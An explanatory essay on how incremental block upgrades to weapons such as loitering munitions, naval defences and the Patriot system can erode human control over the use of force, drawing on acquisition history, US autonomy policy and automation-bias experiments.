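# Incremental weapons upgrades and human control over the use of force

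## What are incremental upgrades, and what does human control over a weapon mean?

Incremental acquisition is the practice of buying a weapon in successive usable versions instead of waiting for a finished design. An armed force fields a first version, and engineers keep changing the seeker, the radar or the software, sometimes for decades. A block upgrade is a numbered package of such changes for a weapon already in production or service. Many of these packages automate part of finding, choosing and attacking targets, and most are modest on their own. Whether a series of them can leave people with less control over the use of force than anyone meant to accept depends on how militaries buy equipment and on what it means for a person to control a weapon. These two subjects have separate literatures, and few people read both.

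### From a software diagram to a buying policy

The method's best-known source is in software engineering. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) described a way of building programs for customers who cannot specify at the start what they need. Boehm worked at TRW, an American defence contractor, where the standard method, as elsewhere, was the "waterfall", in which requirements came first, followed by design, code and testing, and each of the early stages ended with a complete document. Boehm thought this suited a compiler but failed for most interactive software, because teams wrote elaborate specifications of interfaces they did not yet understand, and then large amounts of unusable code.

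In the spiral model, a project repeats the same steps in cycles. In each cycle, the team sets out the objectives for some part of the product, the alternative ways of building it and the constraints. It then identifies the uncertainties most likely to make the project fail and works on those first, using a prototype, a simulation or a survey. After the team builds the next version, the people with a stake in the product review the cycle's work and commit to a plan for the next one. Boehm's example was a TRW project to make programmers more productive, whose initial goal was only a significant increase at reasonable cost. Five people working part time for two or three months concluded that doubling productivity in five years was feasible, and that one candidate solution, a single shared computer, would break security rules. The requirements could not have been made exact without this work.

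Boehm held that his spiral model covers enhancements to existing programs as well as new development. Experience with a program in use suggests further improvements, which begin a new spiral, so the method has no natural end. The review at the end of each turn of the spiral covers only what that turn produced and the plan for the next. A project could add a review that looks back to the beginning, but Boehm's model does not call for one.

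The Pentagon took an early interest in the model and sponsored a restatement of it, Boehm's *Spiral Development* (2000). That September, a workshop considered the software method alongside the purchase of whole military systems, as *Spiral Development and Evolutionary Acquisition* (Hansen, Foreman and colleagues, 2001) reported. In April 2002 Edward Aldridge, then the department's head of acquisition, issued a memorandum defining spiral development and evolutionary acquisition, the department's name for buying in increments. Its acquisition instruction of May 2003 made evolutionary acquisition the preferred strategy. Washington Technology's *What is spiral development?* (June 2003) explained that the attraction was getting newer technology into large platforms, such as assault vehicles, much sooner.

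The 2003 instruction allowed two routes. In "incremental development", a narrower term than incremental acquisition, the buyer knows the final requirement at the outset and meets it in stages as the technology matures. In spiral development, the buyer knows what capability it wants but works out the final requirements along the way, based on users' feedback and the state of the technology. When the department reissued the instruction in December 2008, it kept evolutionary acquisition but dropped the term "spiral". The practice continued under plainer names (block, increment, release), and newer ways of buying software have shortened the time between versions.

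Spiral development is the harder case for human control because the final requirement is not known at the start. The officials who approve version one cannot assess the automation in version five, since nobody has thought of it yet. When the final requirement is written down in advance, somebody can in principle review the plans for the finished weapon before engineers build the first version.

Buyers still have good reasons to work this way. Troops get something usable years earlier. Engineers can leave an immature component for a later block, so that its failure delays one upgrade and not the whole weapon. People also learn things from using a weapon that no requirements document contains. Boehm describes typical users as unable to describe the right product but able to recognise it on sight. The same openness to change lets a force repair a weapon whose operators have lost track of what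 it is doing, which is relevant to worries about a gradual loss of control.

Boehm also warned about growth without a plan. Programs that evolved separately may later have to work closely together. Temporary work-arounds also tend to become constraints that nobody can remove, as when a committee makes clumsy equipment codes the company standard just before someone offers better ones. Similarly, a stopgap way of confirming targets in one version of a weapon could become something that every other component depends on three versions later.

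Several bodies share the work of approving an upgrade. In a typical US programme, requirements staff state what the force needs, and the programme office turns that into a budget, a contract and a schedule. A configuration control board, usually under the programme manager, decides on each change to the documented design. It considers how the change would affect cost, schedule, performance, safety and the connected parts, and compares it with the current design, which is the one it last approved. Some changes to autonomy also need a senior review by top Pentagon officials. All these people can do their jobs well without comparing today's weapon with the one from four versions ago.

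### The steps of an attack

A small loitering munition illustrates what an upgrade might take over. It is an aircraft with a camera and a warhead that circles over an area until its operator finds something to attack, then dives into the target. In this example, the operator flies it by hand over a video link. The attack follows an engagement sequence, which is part of what soldiers call the kill chain.

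1. Detection. The operator notices a shape at the edge of a wood.
2. Tracking. The operator keeps the camera on it as it moves.
3. Identification. The operator works out that it is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, and that it is not a recovery vehicle collecting wounded crew.
4. Selection. The operator decides to attack this tank and not the one behind it, or neither.
5. Firing. For this weapon, firing means committing to the dive and steering it.
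6. Assessment. The munition is gone, so someone looks through another camera to learn what it hit and whether a second attack makes sense.

Real weapons of this kind already automate some of the steps. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance system could follow the chosen target even after the link to the operator failed.

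The steps depend on each other, so automating one changes the others. Suppose an upgrade formally automates only detection, with software that draws boxes around the vehicles in the video. The operator still does all the identifying and selecting, but probably among the boxed objects, and is unlikely to examine a vehicle that the software missed.

### Three kinds of weapon in US policy

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The governing text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered in June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Public sources do not confirm that a new version has replaced the 2023 text, whose definitions follow.

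An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has described one in Russian service since February 2025, the V2U loitering munition. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can attack without an operator's approval, but the operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

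A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Many writers use different terms for the same categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", supervised ones as having a human "on the loop" and the remaining autonomous ones as having a human "out of the loop". It also notes that the official definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A crude weapon can therefore be autonomous, and a very advanced one can be semi-autonomous.

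The Department of Defense lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. They include acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cuing them to the operator, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and homing in at the end, and the list is open-ended. In the munition above, software could find, track and classify the tanks, point them out to the operator, time the attack and steer the dive. Successive upgrades could add these functions, and the weapon would remain semi-autonomous as long as the operator selected the targets.

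The line depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a class of targets, such as every tank of a given model, does not. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one. An operator selected the formation, but software would have to identify which tanks in the area had belonged to it.

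Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its users' intentions as well as its capability. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only what an operator has selected, so one piece of hardware may seem to fit both descriptions. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. A design setting and a procedure keep such a drone semi-autonomous. Some homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Changing the procedure, or the distance from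 which crews fire, changes how likely the missile is to attack only that target, even if the missile itself is not modified.

### Control or judgment

"Meaningful human control", one of two phrases competing as the standard that weapons should meet, comes from campaigners. In 2013 Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, began circulating papers that argued for such control over individual attacks as a requirement of international law. The phrase caught on at the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a number of states have endorsed it. It means, roughly, that people should understand particular uses of force, decide on them and be able to stop them. The lack of an agreed definition has probably helped the phrase gain support, because governments could agree that people should control autonomous weapons even though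 they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

The United States requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The phrase sets no minimum level. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. The Service adds that this judgment requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

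In practice, the two standards differ over which decision counts. Suppose a ship's captain switches on an automatic defensive gun for an hour in an empty stretch of sea. Under the US standard, the decision to switch it on can by itself supply the appropriate judgment if the captain knows the gun and the surroundings. A requirement for meaningful control over each attack depends on whether the attack is the full hour or a single burst of fire, and its supporters disagree about that. The flexibility of the US standard has some merit here, because a rule strict enough for a strike on a town would make it impossible to shoot down an incoming missile in time.

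But a standard with no fixed minimum can also fall. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that this has been happening for decades, and that the weapons states build and use have shaped what they treat as sufficient human control more than their declarations have. On this view, each new design that reduces the operator's part and meets no objection makes the reduced part look normal. The evidence, from open sources on air defences, loitering munitions and targeting-support software, shows fairly well that designers have given operators less to do and made the remaining tasks harder. It shows less well that states have accepted this as the proper level of control, since a government may have many reasons for saying nothing about a foreign weapon. If Bode is even partly right, though, upgrades can lower the standard by which later upgrades are judged.

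There have been attempts to make the American phrase more specific, including a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would require weapons to allow supervision, include a means to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes that enable manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. Such a list is useful because an inspector could check most of it.

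### Parts of control that one can observe

It is nearly impossible to tell whether an upgrade reduced human control when control is treated as a single quality. Dividing control into parts that leave evidence in designs, manuals, test reports and accident investigations makes this easier. Five parts cover most of what the two standards are meant to ensure. The upgrades in the table are illustrative.

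| Part of control | What an observer can check | An upgrade that would reduce it | An upgrade that would add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator knows | What the display shows about the target and the weapon, and whether trained operators read it correctly | A label reading "hostile" with no sign of the evidence | A sharper camera |
| Time available | Seconds between a usable warning and the last moment to decide | A faster automatic firing sequence | A radar with longer range |
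| Choices open | Whether the operator can wait, switch targets or ask for more information, and how often operators do | A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" | A mode for choosing a new target in flight |
| Power to stop | Whether an abort command reaches the weapon, and until when it works | Homing that continues after the link fails | A two-way link to a missile that had none |
| Limits set beforehand | The area, duration and target types fixed before launch, and what happens at the edge | A longer flight time | A boundary beyond which the warhead disarms |

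Evidence that the first two parts matter comes from failures. Bode draws on the shooting down of three airliners (an Iranian one in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020) and on two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which air defences hit their own side. Operators who supervise an automated system have little to do for long stretches and then must act at once. They may misread what a complex system is doing, and they often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. The cases establish that a person with full formal authority to refuse may be unable to use it. Because the cases are all failures, they cannot show how often supervision works, and it must have worked in many other engagements.

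Official texts focus most on the power to stop, perhaps because it is the easiest to specify. The White House memorandum defines "controllability", for AI systems in general, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition covers the power to stop and part of what the operator knows, but it omits the limits that people set before launch, which for some weapons are nearly all the control there is. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, attacks only radar emitters, which is a narrow limit on target type. But a later model can search for up to nine hours, during which a good deal can change around a radar. The Department of Defense does address these limits. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else to break off or obtain further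 input from the operator.

The five parts of control can't be measured in a common unit. An upgrade may add ten seconds of warning but remove the option to abort late, and no formula gives the net change in control. One part can sometimes compensate for another, as when a tight boundary around an empty area makes up for a weak data link. Anyone who claims that control over a weapon has eroded should therefore name the part that shrank and the earlier version used for comparison, and should also account for any parts that grew.

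### Can every step be acceptable and the sum not?

Suppose an operator has 60 seconds to decide, and five successive upgrades each cut this time by a fifth, to 48, 38, 31, 25 and then 20 seconds. An official who asks each time whether the new version is much quicker than the last can fairly answer no, even though the five upgrades together remove two thirds of the operator's time. If checking a target with another unit takes 30 seconds, the fourth upgrade makes that check impossible, although it cuts the time by the same proportion as the third.

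Upgrades can also combine. A homing missile with a longer range can fly for longer, which gives things on the ground more time to move. A seeker with a wider field of view takes in more objects it could home in on. Either upgrade may be harmless alone, but together they raise the chance that the missile finds something its operator never saw. The upgrades need not be to the same weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, in which case an upgrade to a distant sensor or a headquarters program would also count.

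However, if reviewers assess the whole weapon at every upgrade against a fixed standard, a series of approvals cannot hide an unacceptable cumulative change, because the latest review already covers it. In the example above, a rule that operators must have at least 30 seconds would have stopped the fourth upgrade no matter how small it was. The worry about small steps therefore applies only where reviewers look at the difference from the last version, where the standard drifts along with practice, or where a change is too minor to be reviewed at all. Whether any of these happens depends on the weapon and the review procedure, and the answer may differ for a missile battery, a ship's gun and a drone.

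## How does an upgrade move a decision from the operator to the machine?

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing something that a person used to do. This definition covers only the task that moves to the machine, but Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that automation also changes the human activity that remains. An operator who used to search for targets and now checks what software has found has a different job, even if the same button fires the weapon. Upgrades cause such changes by at least five routes, some of which do not look like automation.

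### Five routes

An upgrade can automate a step that comes before the decision to strike. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 400 vehicles in an afternoon, and new software shows the operator only the 12 that it classifies as military. The operator still approves or rejects each target, but can now correct only mistakes among those 12, such as a bus classified as military. If the software leaves out an ambulance standing beside a tank, the operator may approve a strike on the tank without learning that the ambulance was there.

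Some filtering is harmless and even necessary. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, analysed a planned control station for a new version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, which operators would be able to redirect to a different target in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. When a new target appears, someone has to find the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead, and a computer can do this by fixed rules without hiding anything the operator needs. But choosing the best of the remaining missiles may depend on things the computer has no data about, such as an intelligence tip that another target will soon appear, so Cummings and Guerlain favoured a lot of automation for the search and little for the choice. Many filters are harder to classify than a fuel check, because deciding whether something is a military vehicle,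 for example, usually takes some judgement.

An upgrade can also change the default from "fire if approved" to "fire unless stopped". Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale of automation, first proposed by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, that runs from no computer help to a computer that ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. Moving up this one level reverses the effect of human inattention. Suppose that over a long war an air defence battery's software mistakes 100 friendly aircraft for enemies, and that its operators, tired or busy, fail to respond in time in one case out of ten. If the battery needs approval to fire, those ten lapses do no harm. If it fires unless stopped, it fires at ten friendly aircraft. But if the 100 aircraft are real attackers,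 the approval rule lets ten of them through. Different defaults might therefore be reasonable for a ship in an empty sea and a battery next to a civilian airport.

Adding an automatic mode to a weapon can erode operators' ability to use the manual one. For example, a hand-aimed gun might gain an automatic mode for mass attacks. If crews find the new mode quicker and leave it on, and instructors spend their hours on it, then after a few years hardly anyone will aim well by hand, even though the manual mode is still in the handbook. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes human factors research which found that people whom automation has kept out of the work for long periods lose the skill to take it back, and that the better the automation, the less likely they are to take over successfully when they need to.

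An upgrade can also widen what an existing mode covers. An automatic mode that engages only objects approaching at more than 200 metres per second will ignore small drones. Lowering the limit to 40 would include them, but also helicopters and light aircraft. If another update increases the radius that a loitering munition may search from 5 to 10 kilometres, the area grows from 79 to 314 square kilometres. The operator's screen and buttons may look the same after either update.

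How much this matters depends on where one thinks control takes place. Schraagen argues that people are in control when they set such limits in advance, and that a missile sent at one target differs only in degree from a munition sent to search for a class of targets. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that control at the moment of use is decisive and requires operators who understand the weapon and the situation and can question the machine's choice. Schraagen is right that much control comes before launch, but limits set in advance cover only situations that somebody foresaw, and the wider they are, the more they leave to whoever is watching at the time.

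Finally, an upgrade can give one operator more weapons. If each munition sends a request every ten minutes and each decision takes a minute, one munition occupies a tenth of the operator's time and ten occupy all of it. When two requests arrive together, one has to wait or both get less than a minute. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, which discusses fighter pilots supervising AI-enabled drones, gives an example in which the software wrongly lists a civilian aircraft as a target and the pilot, in the rush, misses the error. Adding weapons in this way usually depends on earlier automation, since one person can't fly ten munitions by hand.

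### A control profile

Parasuraman and colleagues divide what a system does into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In a weapon, acquisition roughly covers detection and tracking, analysis covers identification, decision selection covers choosing a target, and action covers firing at it. A control profile records the level of each function in one version of a weapon, so that versions can be compared.

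Five levels are enough for a rough profile. At level 0 a person does the work unaided, and at level 1 a machine helps. At level 2 the machine does the work, but a person must approve the result before it is used. At level 3 the result takes effect unless a person intervenes, and at level 4 no person can intervene.

A remotely operated gun that protects an airfield from drones could be upgraded in three steps. In the first version, a radar beeps when something comes near. The operator then identifies the object with a camera, aims with a joystick that drives the gun's motors, and decides whether to fire. Upgrade A adds software that finds flying objects and labels them as drones, birds or aircraft. Upgrade B adds software that picks the most urgent drone and aims at it, then waits for the operator's approval to fire. Upgrade C lets the gun fire after five seconds unless the operator presses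 "stop".

| Function | First version | After upgrade A | After upgrade B | After upgrade C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Analysing information | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Selecting the target | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Aiming and firing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Upgrade A changes the profile most, yet US policy would class the gun as semi-autonomous before and after it, because the operator still selects every target. Upgrade C raises two entries by one level each, and it turns the gun into an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The policy is right to pick out that change, since the gun now fires if the operator is distracted, and previously it would not have. But someone who reviewed upgrade C alone would miss that the operator, who has five seconds to press "stop", is relying on labels that upgrade A introduced and may not have had to tell a drone from a bird for years.

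The levels are ranks, so adding them up would be meaningless. The profile also does not cover two of the five routes. If another upgrade doubled the gun's range or put one operator in charge of six guns, every entry in the table would stay the same. A profile for practical use therefore needs two more rows, one for the limits on targets, area and time, and one for the number of weapons per operator.

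### The time budget

The usual argument for automatic firing is that people are too slow, and for ships it rests on geometry. Radar waves bend only slightly around the Earth, so a missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this is about 27.6 kilometres. A missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

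Most of the ship's own preparations use up part of the same 92 or 31 seconds. Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away, so that the wreckage does not hit the ship, and that the interceptor averages 600 metres per second. Suppose also that the radar needs 8 seconds to establish a steady track, identification takes 10, and the launcher takes 2. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real ship.

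| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92.1 | 30.7 |
| Last 3 km, too close to intercept | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Launch | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Tracking | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Identification | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Left for a person to decide | 57.1 | 2.4 |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the total time by two thirds, but it cuts the time left for the person by 96 per cent, because the fixed steps still take as long. Allowing time for a second shot if the first misses, with 3 seconds for the crew to see the result, reduces the 57 seconds to about 42 against the slower missile, while the fast missile leaves no time for a second shot.

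The operator loses all this time because an enemy bought a faster missile, even though the ship itself has not changed. The loss of control comes before automatic firing, which is a possible response to it. Comparing only the ship's upgrades would therefore wrongly attribute the whole change to the automatic mode.

Some other responses give the operator more time. If software cuts tracking and identification from 18 seconds to 6, the operator facing the fast missile has 14 seconds instead of 2, but less idea of how the software identified it. Raising the radar from 20 to 30 metres extends the horizon to 31.8 kilometres, which adds 14 seconds against the slow missile and fewer than 5 against the fast one. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the missile from 235 kilometres, more than four minutes away even at 900 metres per second. A sensor upgrade can therefore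 do more for human control than any change to the weapon, if the data link works and the missile is not launched from much closer than that distance.

If the crew chooses automatic firing, it makes its only decision earlier, when it switches the mode on. That decision is about a class of possible attacks, not the object on the radar.

### What people do with a machine's advice

When an upgrade leaves the final decision with a person, how much control remains depends on how that person uses the machine's advice. One error is automation bias, which means relying on automation more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on bad advice or by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

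The largest experiment in a military setting is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst and right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that learning about AI first increases people's trust in it and later reduces it.

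However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the 5 untimed practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Cummings and Guerlain gave their participants more preparation, training 64 University of Virginia undergraduates for an hour and a half. Each student then used a paper chart of the available missiles to choose which Tomahawk to redirect to a new target, once with symbols ranking the three best candidates and once without. For half of the students, the ranking's recommendation was wrong because it did not account for a piece of intelligence. Students were significantly faster with the rankings, and those given a wrong ranking took no longer than the others, so they apparently did not stop to think about the conflict. The rankings did not significantly change overall accuracy, but students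 made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024).

Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that this does not establish cause and effect, because a problem with contradictory information may be harder anyway. They still left the rankings out of the next prototype and kept only the automatic search for candidates. Work with a paper chart and a class of students was enough to stop this step of automation before it reached a weapon.

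Time pressure may increase reliance on the machine. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested this with Tomahawk missile planning in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*. People under time pressure used the automation significantly more often, but they did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

The most alarming numbers come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which 135 participants took part in simulated drone strikes. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images. After they answered, a humanoid robot gave a random opinion, and they chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification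 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 72 to 54 per cent. Reversing the same share of answers at random would have lowered it to about 46 per cent, so participants kept correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The study gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but this made little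 difference to civilians. Training may explain the differences between the groups, as the paper suggests. But the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and statistical adjustment cannot remove the effect of AI becoming a household product in between.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that aversion is the more common error. That figure is probably too high, because the 516 cadet rounds used to calculate it seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 easy rounds with advice, almost the same as the number used.

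Participants followed a robot that answered at random 58 per cent of the time, while cadets followed a mistaken AI only 8 per cent of the time. Part of the gap arises because the robot figure covers only disagreements, whereas the cadet figure also includes rounds in which the cadet had made the same mistake as the AI. Much of the rest is probably due to the evidence each group had. Cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, but the robot's partners had only a fading memory and no feedback to show them that the robot was guessing. If this is right, an upgrade that puts a label next to the raw image is much less risky than one that replaces the image with the label.

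Advice also affects decisions that have no correct answer to check. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After written advice to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their position, and 28 of those changed again after the opposite advice. The first change was almost equally common with robot and human advisers, which counts against the idea that machines have a special influence over people. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may come from being asked again.

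### From volunteers to trained crews

Cadets are closer to serving crews than students are, but crews know their equipment, share the work, and answer to a commander and to rules of engagement. These differences could make crews better at catching errors. Crews may also have used a system for hundreds of hours without seeing it fail, an experience that no experiment with ten or twelve cases can reproduce. For the same reason, we can learn almost nothing from these experiments about vigilance, the ability to watch a quiet screen for hours and still notice a rare event.

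Trained people sometimes defer to automation and sometimes reject it. Cummings and Guerlain describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with correct computer advice did better than pilots without any, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents with the American Patriot missile system in 2003, in which a habit of defaulting to automatic settings played a part. By contrast, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 had rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*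 mentions a pilot in an American test who switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him.

The published results of US Air Force trials with serving operators cover speed and quality, but not whether people caught the software's mistakes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which Henley wrote for the Air Force, describes a 2025 trial in which software drafted battle plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable. Operators who began as sceptics came to trust the tools. In an earlier trial that year, software matched weapons to targets. According to a general whom The War Zone interviewed, the software took about eight seconds and the operators took 16 minutes, but some of the software's options would not have worked, such as using an infrared-guided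 weapon in cloudy weather. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the U.S. Department of War, reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An operator who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output.

Better software does not make the operator's check more effective, and may make it less so. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose the first version of a targeting aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and its wary operators catch 6 of the errors, leaving 4 mistaken attacks. A later version is wrong in only 3 cases, but its operators have come to expect correct answers and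 catch only 1, leaving 2 mistaken attacks. The upgrade has halved the number of mistaken attacks, so a force would have good reason to adopt it. But if the enemy then finds a decoy that brings the error rate back to 10 in 100, operators who still catch only a third of the errors will let about 7 through, compared with 4 under the first version.

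## What did successive upgrades do to human control in the Patriot system?

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence weapon. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a van, called the engagement control station, from which a small crew directs its fire. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Engineers have upgraded the system for four decades, and in 2003 its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, so it is an obvious case for studying how small upgrades add up. Bode and Watts argue that in air defences including Patriot, human control "has come to mean less over time" as machines took over one task after another. Patriot's history fits this only partly, because its most important automation was there from the beginning.

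### The automatic mode came first

The Army developed Patriot to defend against high-performance aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Patriot Air Defense System*, and fielded it in January 1984. The first version already had two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks objects and supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator halts it. Either way, the operator can abort a missile in flight. A separate setting determines whether the computer or the operator identifies a track as friendly or hostile.

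*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, heard this from one of the main contractor's engineers. Near-autonomous operation made sense for Safeguard, since nobody would worry much about mistakes in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that the logic was too brittle to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The Army kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies, but instructed crews in its 1984 guidance not to use it.

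The fair baseline for Patriot is therefore a crew that approves each shot and has an automatic mode it is not supposed to use.

### Upgrades against faster targets

The first large upgrade, PAC-1 (Patriot Advanced Capability), changed only software and gave the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, new search and tracking programs let the radar scan almost straight up, instead of only to 45 degrees. The Army tested the upgrade against a Lance missile in September 1986 and fielded it in July 1988. Crews could still approve shots at aircraft one by one, but ballistic missile engagements were too fast and complicated for that.

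CSIS describes PAC-2 as meant to counter more capable ballistic missiles, such as the Soviet OTR-23. The upgrade included more software changes, better guidance, a new fuze and a warhead with 45-gram fragments instead of 2-gram ones. Production of the new missile had not started when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Army hurried it into service. In early 1991, crews used Patriot in automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, watching the computer's engagements and stepping in only if something looked wrong.

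These packages gave Patriot a new kind of target, against which the existing automatic mode was the practical choice. In the control profile, firing therefore moved from level 2 (approval) to level 3 (a chance to object), even though none of the packages automated the decision to fire. A reviewer with a list of the changes in PAC-1 and PAC-2 would have seen changes to radar angles and warhead fragments, but not this change in human control.

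Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped in 1991, but the Army was very pleased with the system. Hawley writes that the Army then relied too much on the automatic mode and cut its crews' experience and training. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Another upgrade, in 1993, let crews place launchers up to 10 kilometres from the radar, which CSIS says reportedly made the area one battery could defend about five times larger.

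The PAC-3 upgrade, which crews took to war in 2003, included a new interceptor that destroys a ballistic missile by hitting it directly. The interceptor uses its own seeker to search for the target in the last part of the flight. Crews used it alongside improved PAC-2 missiles, and their job against ballistic missiles was still to supervise the system.

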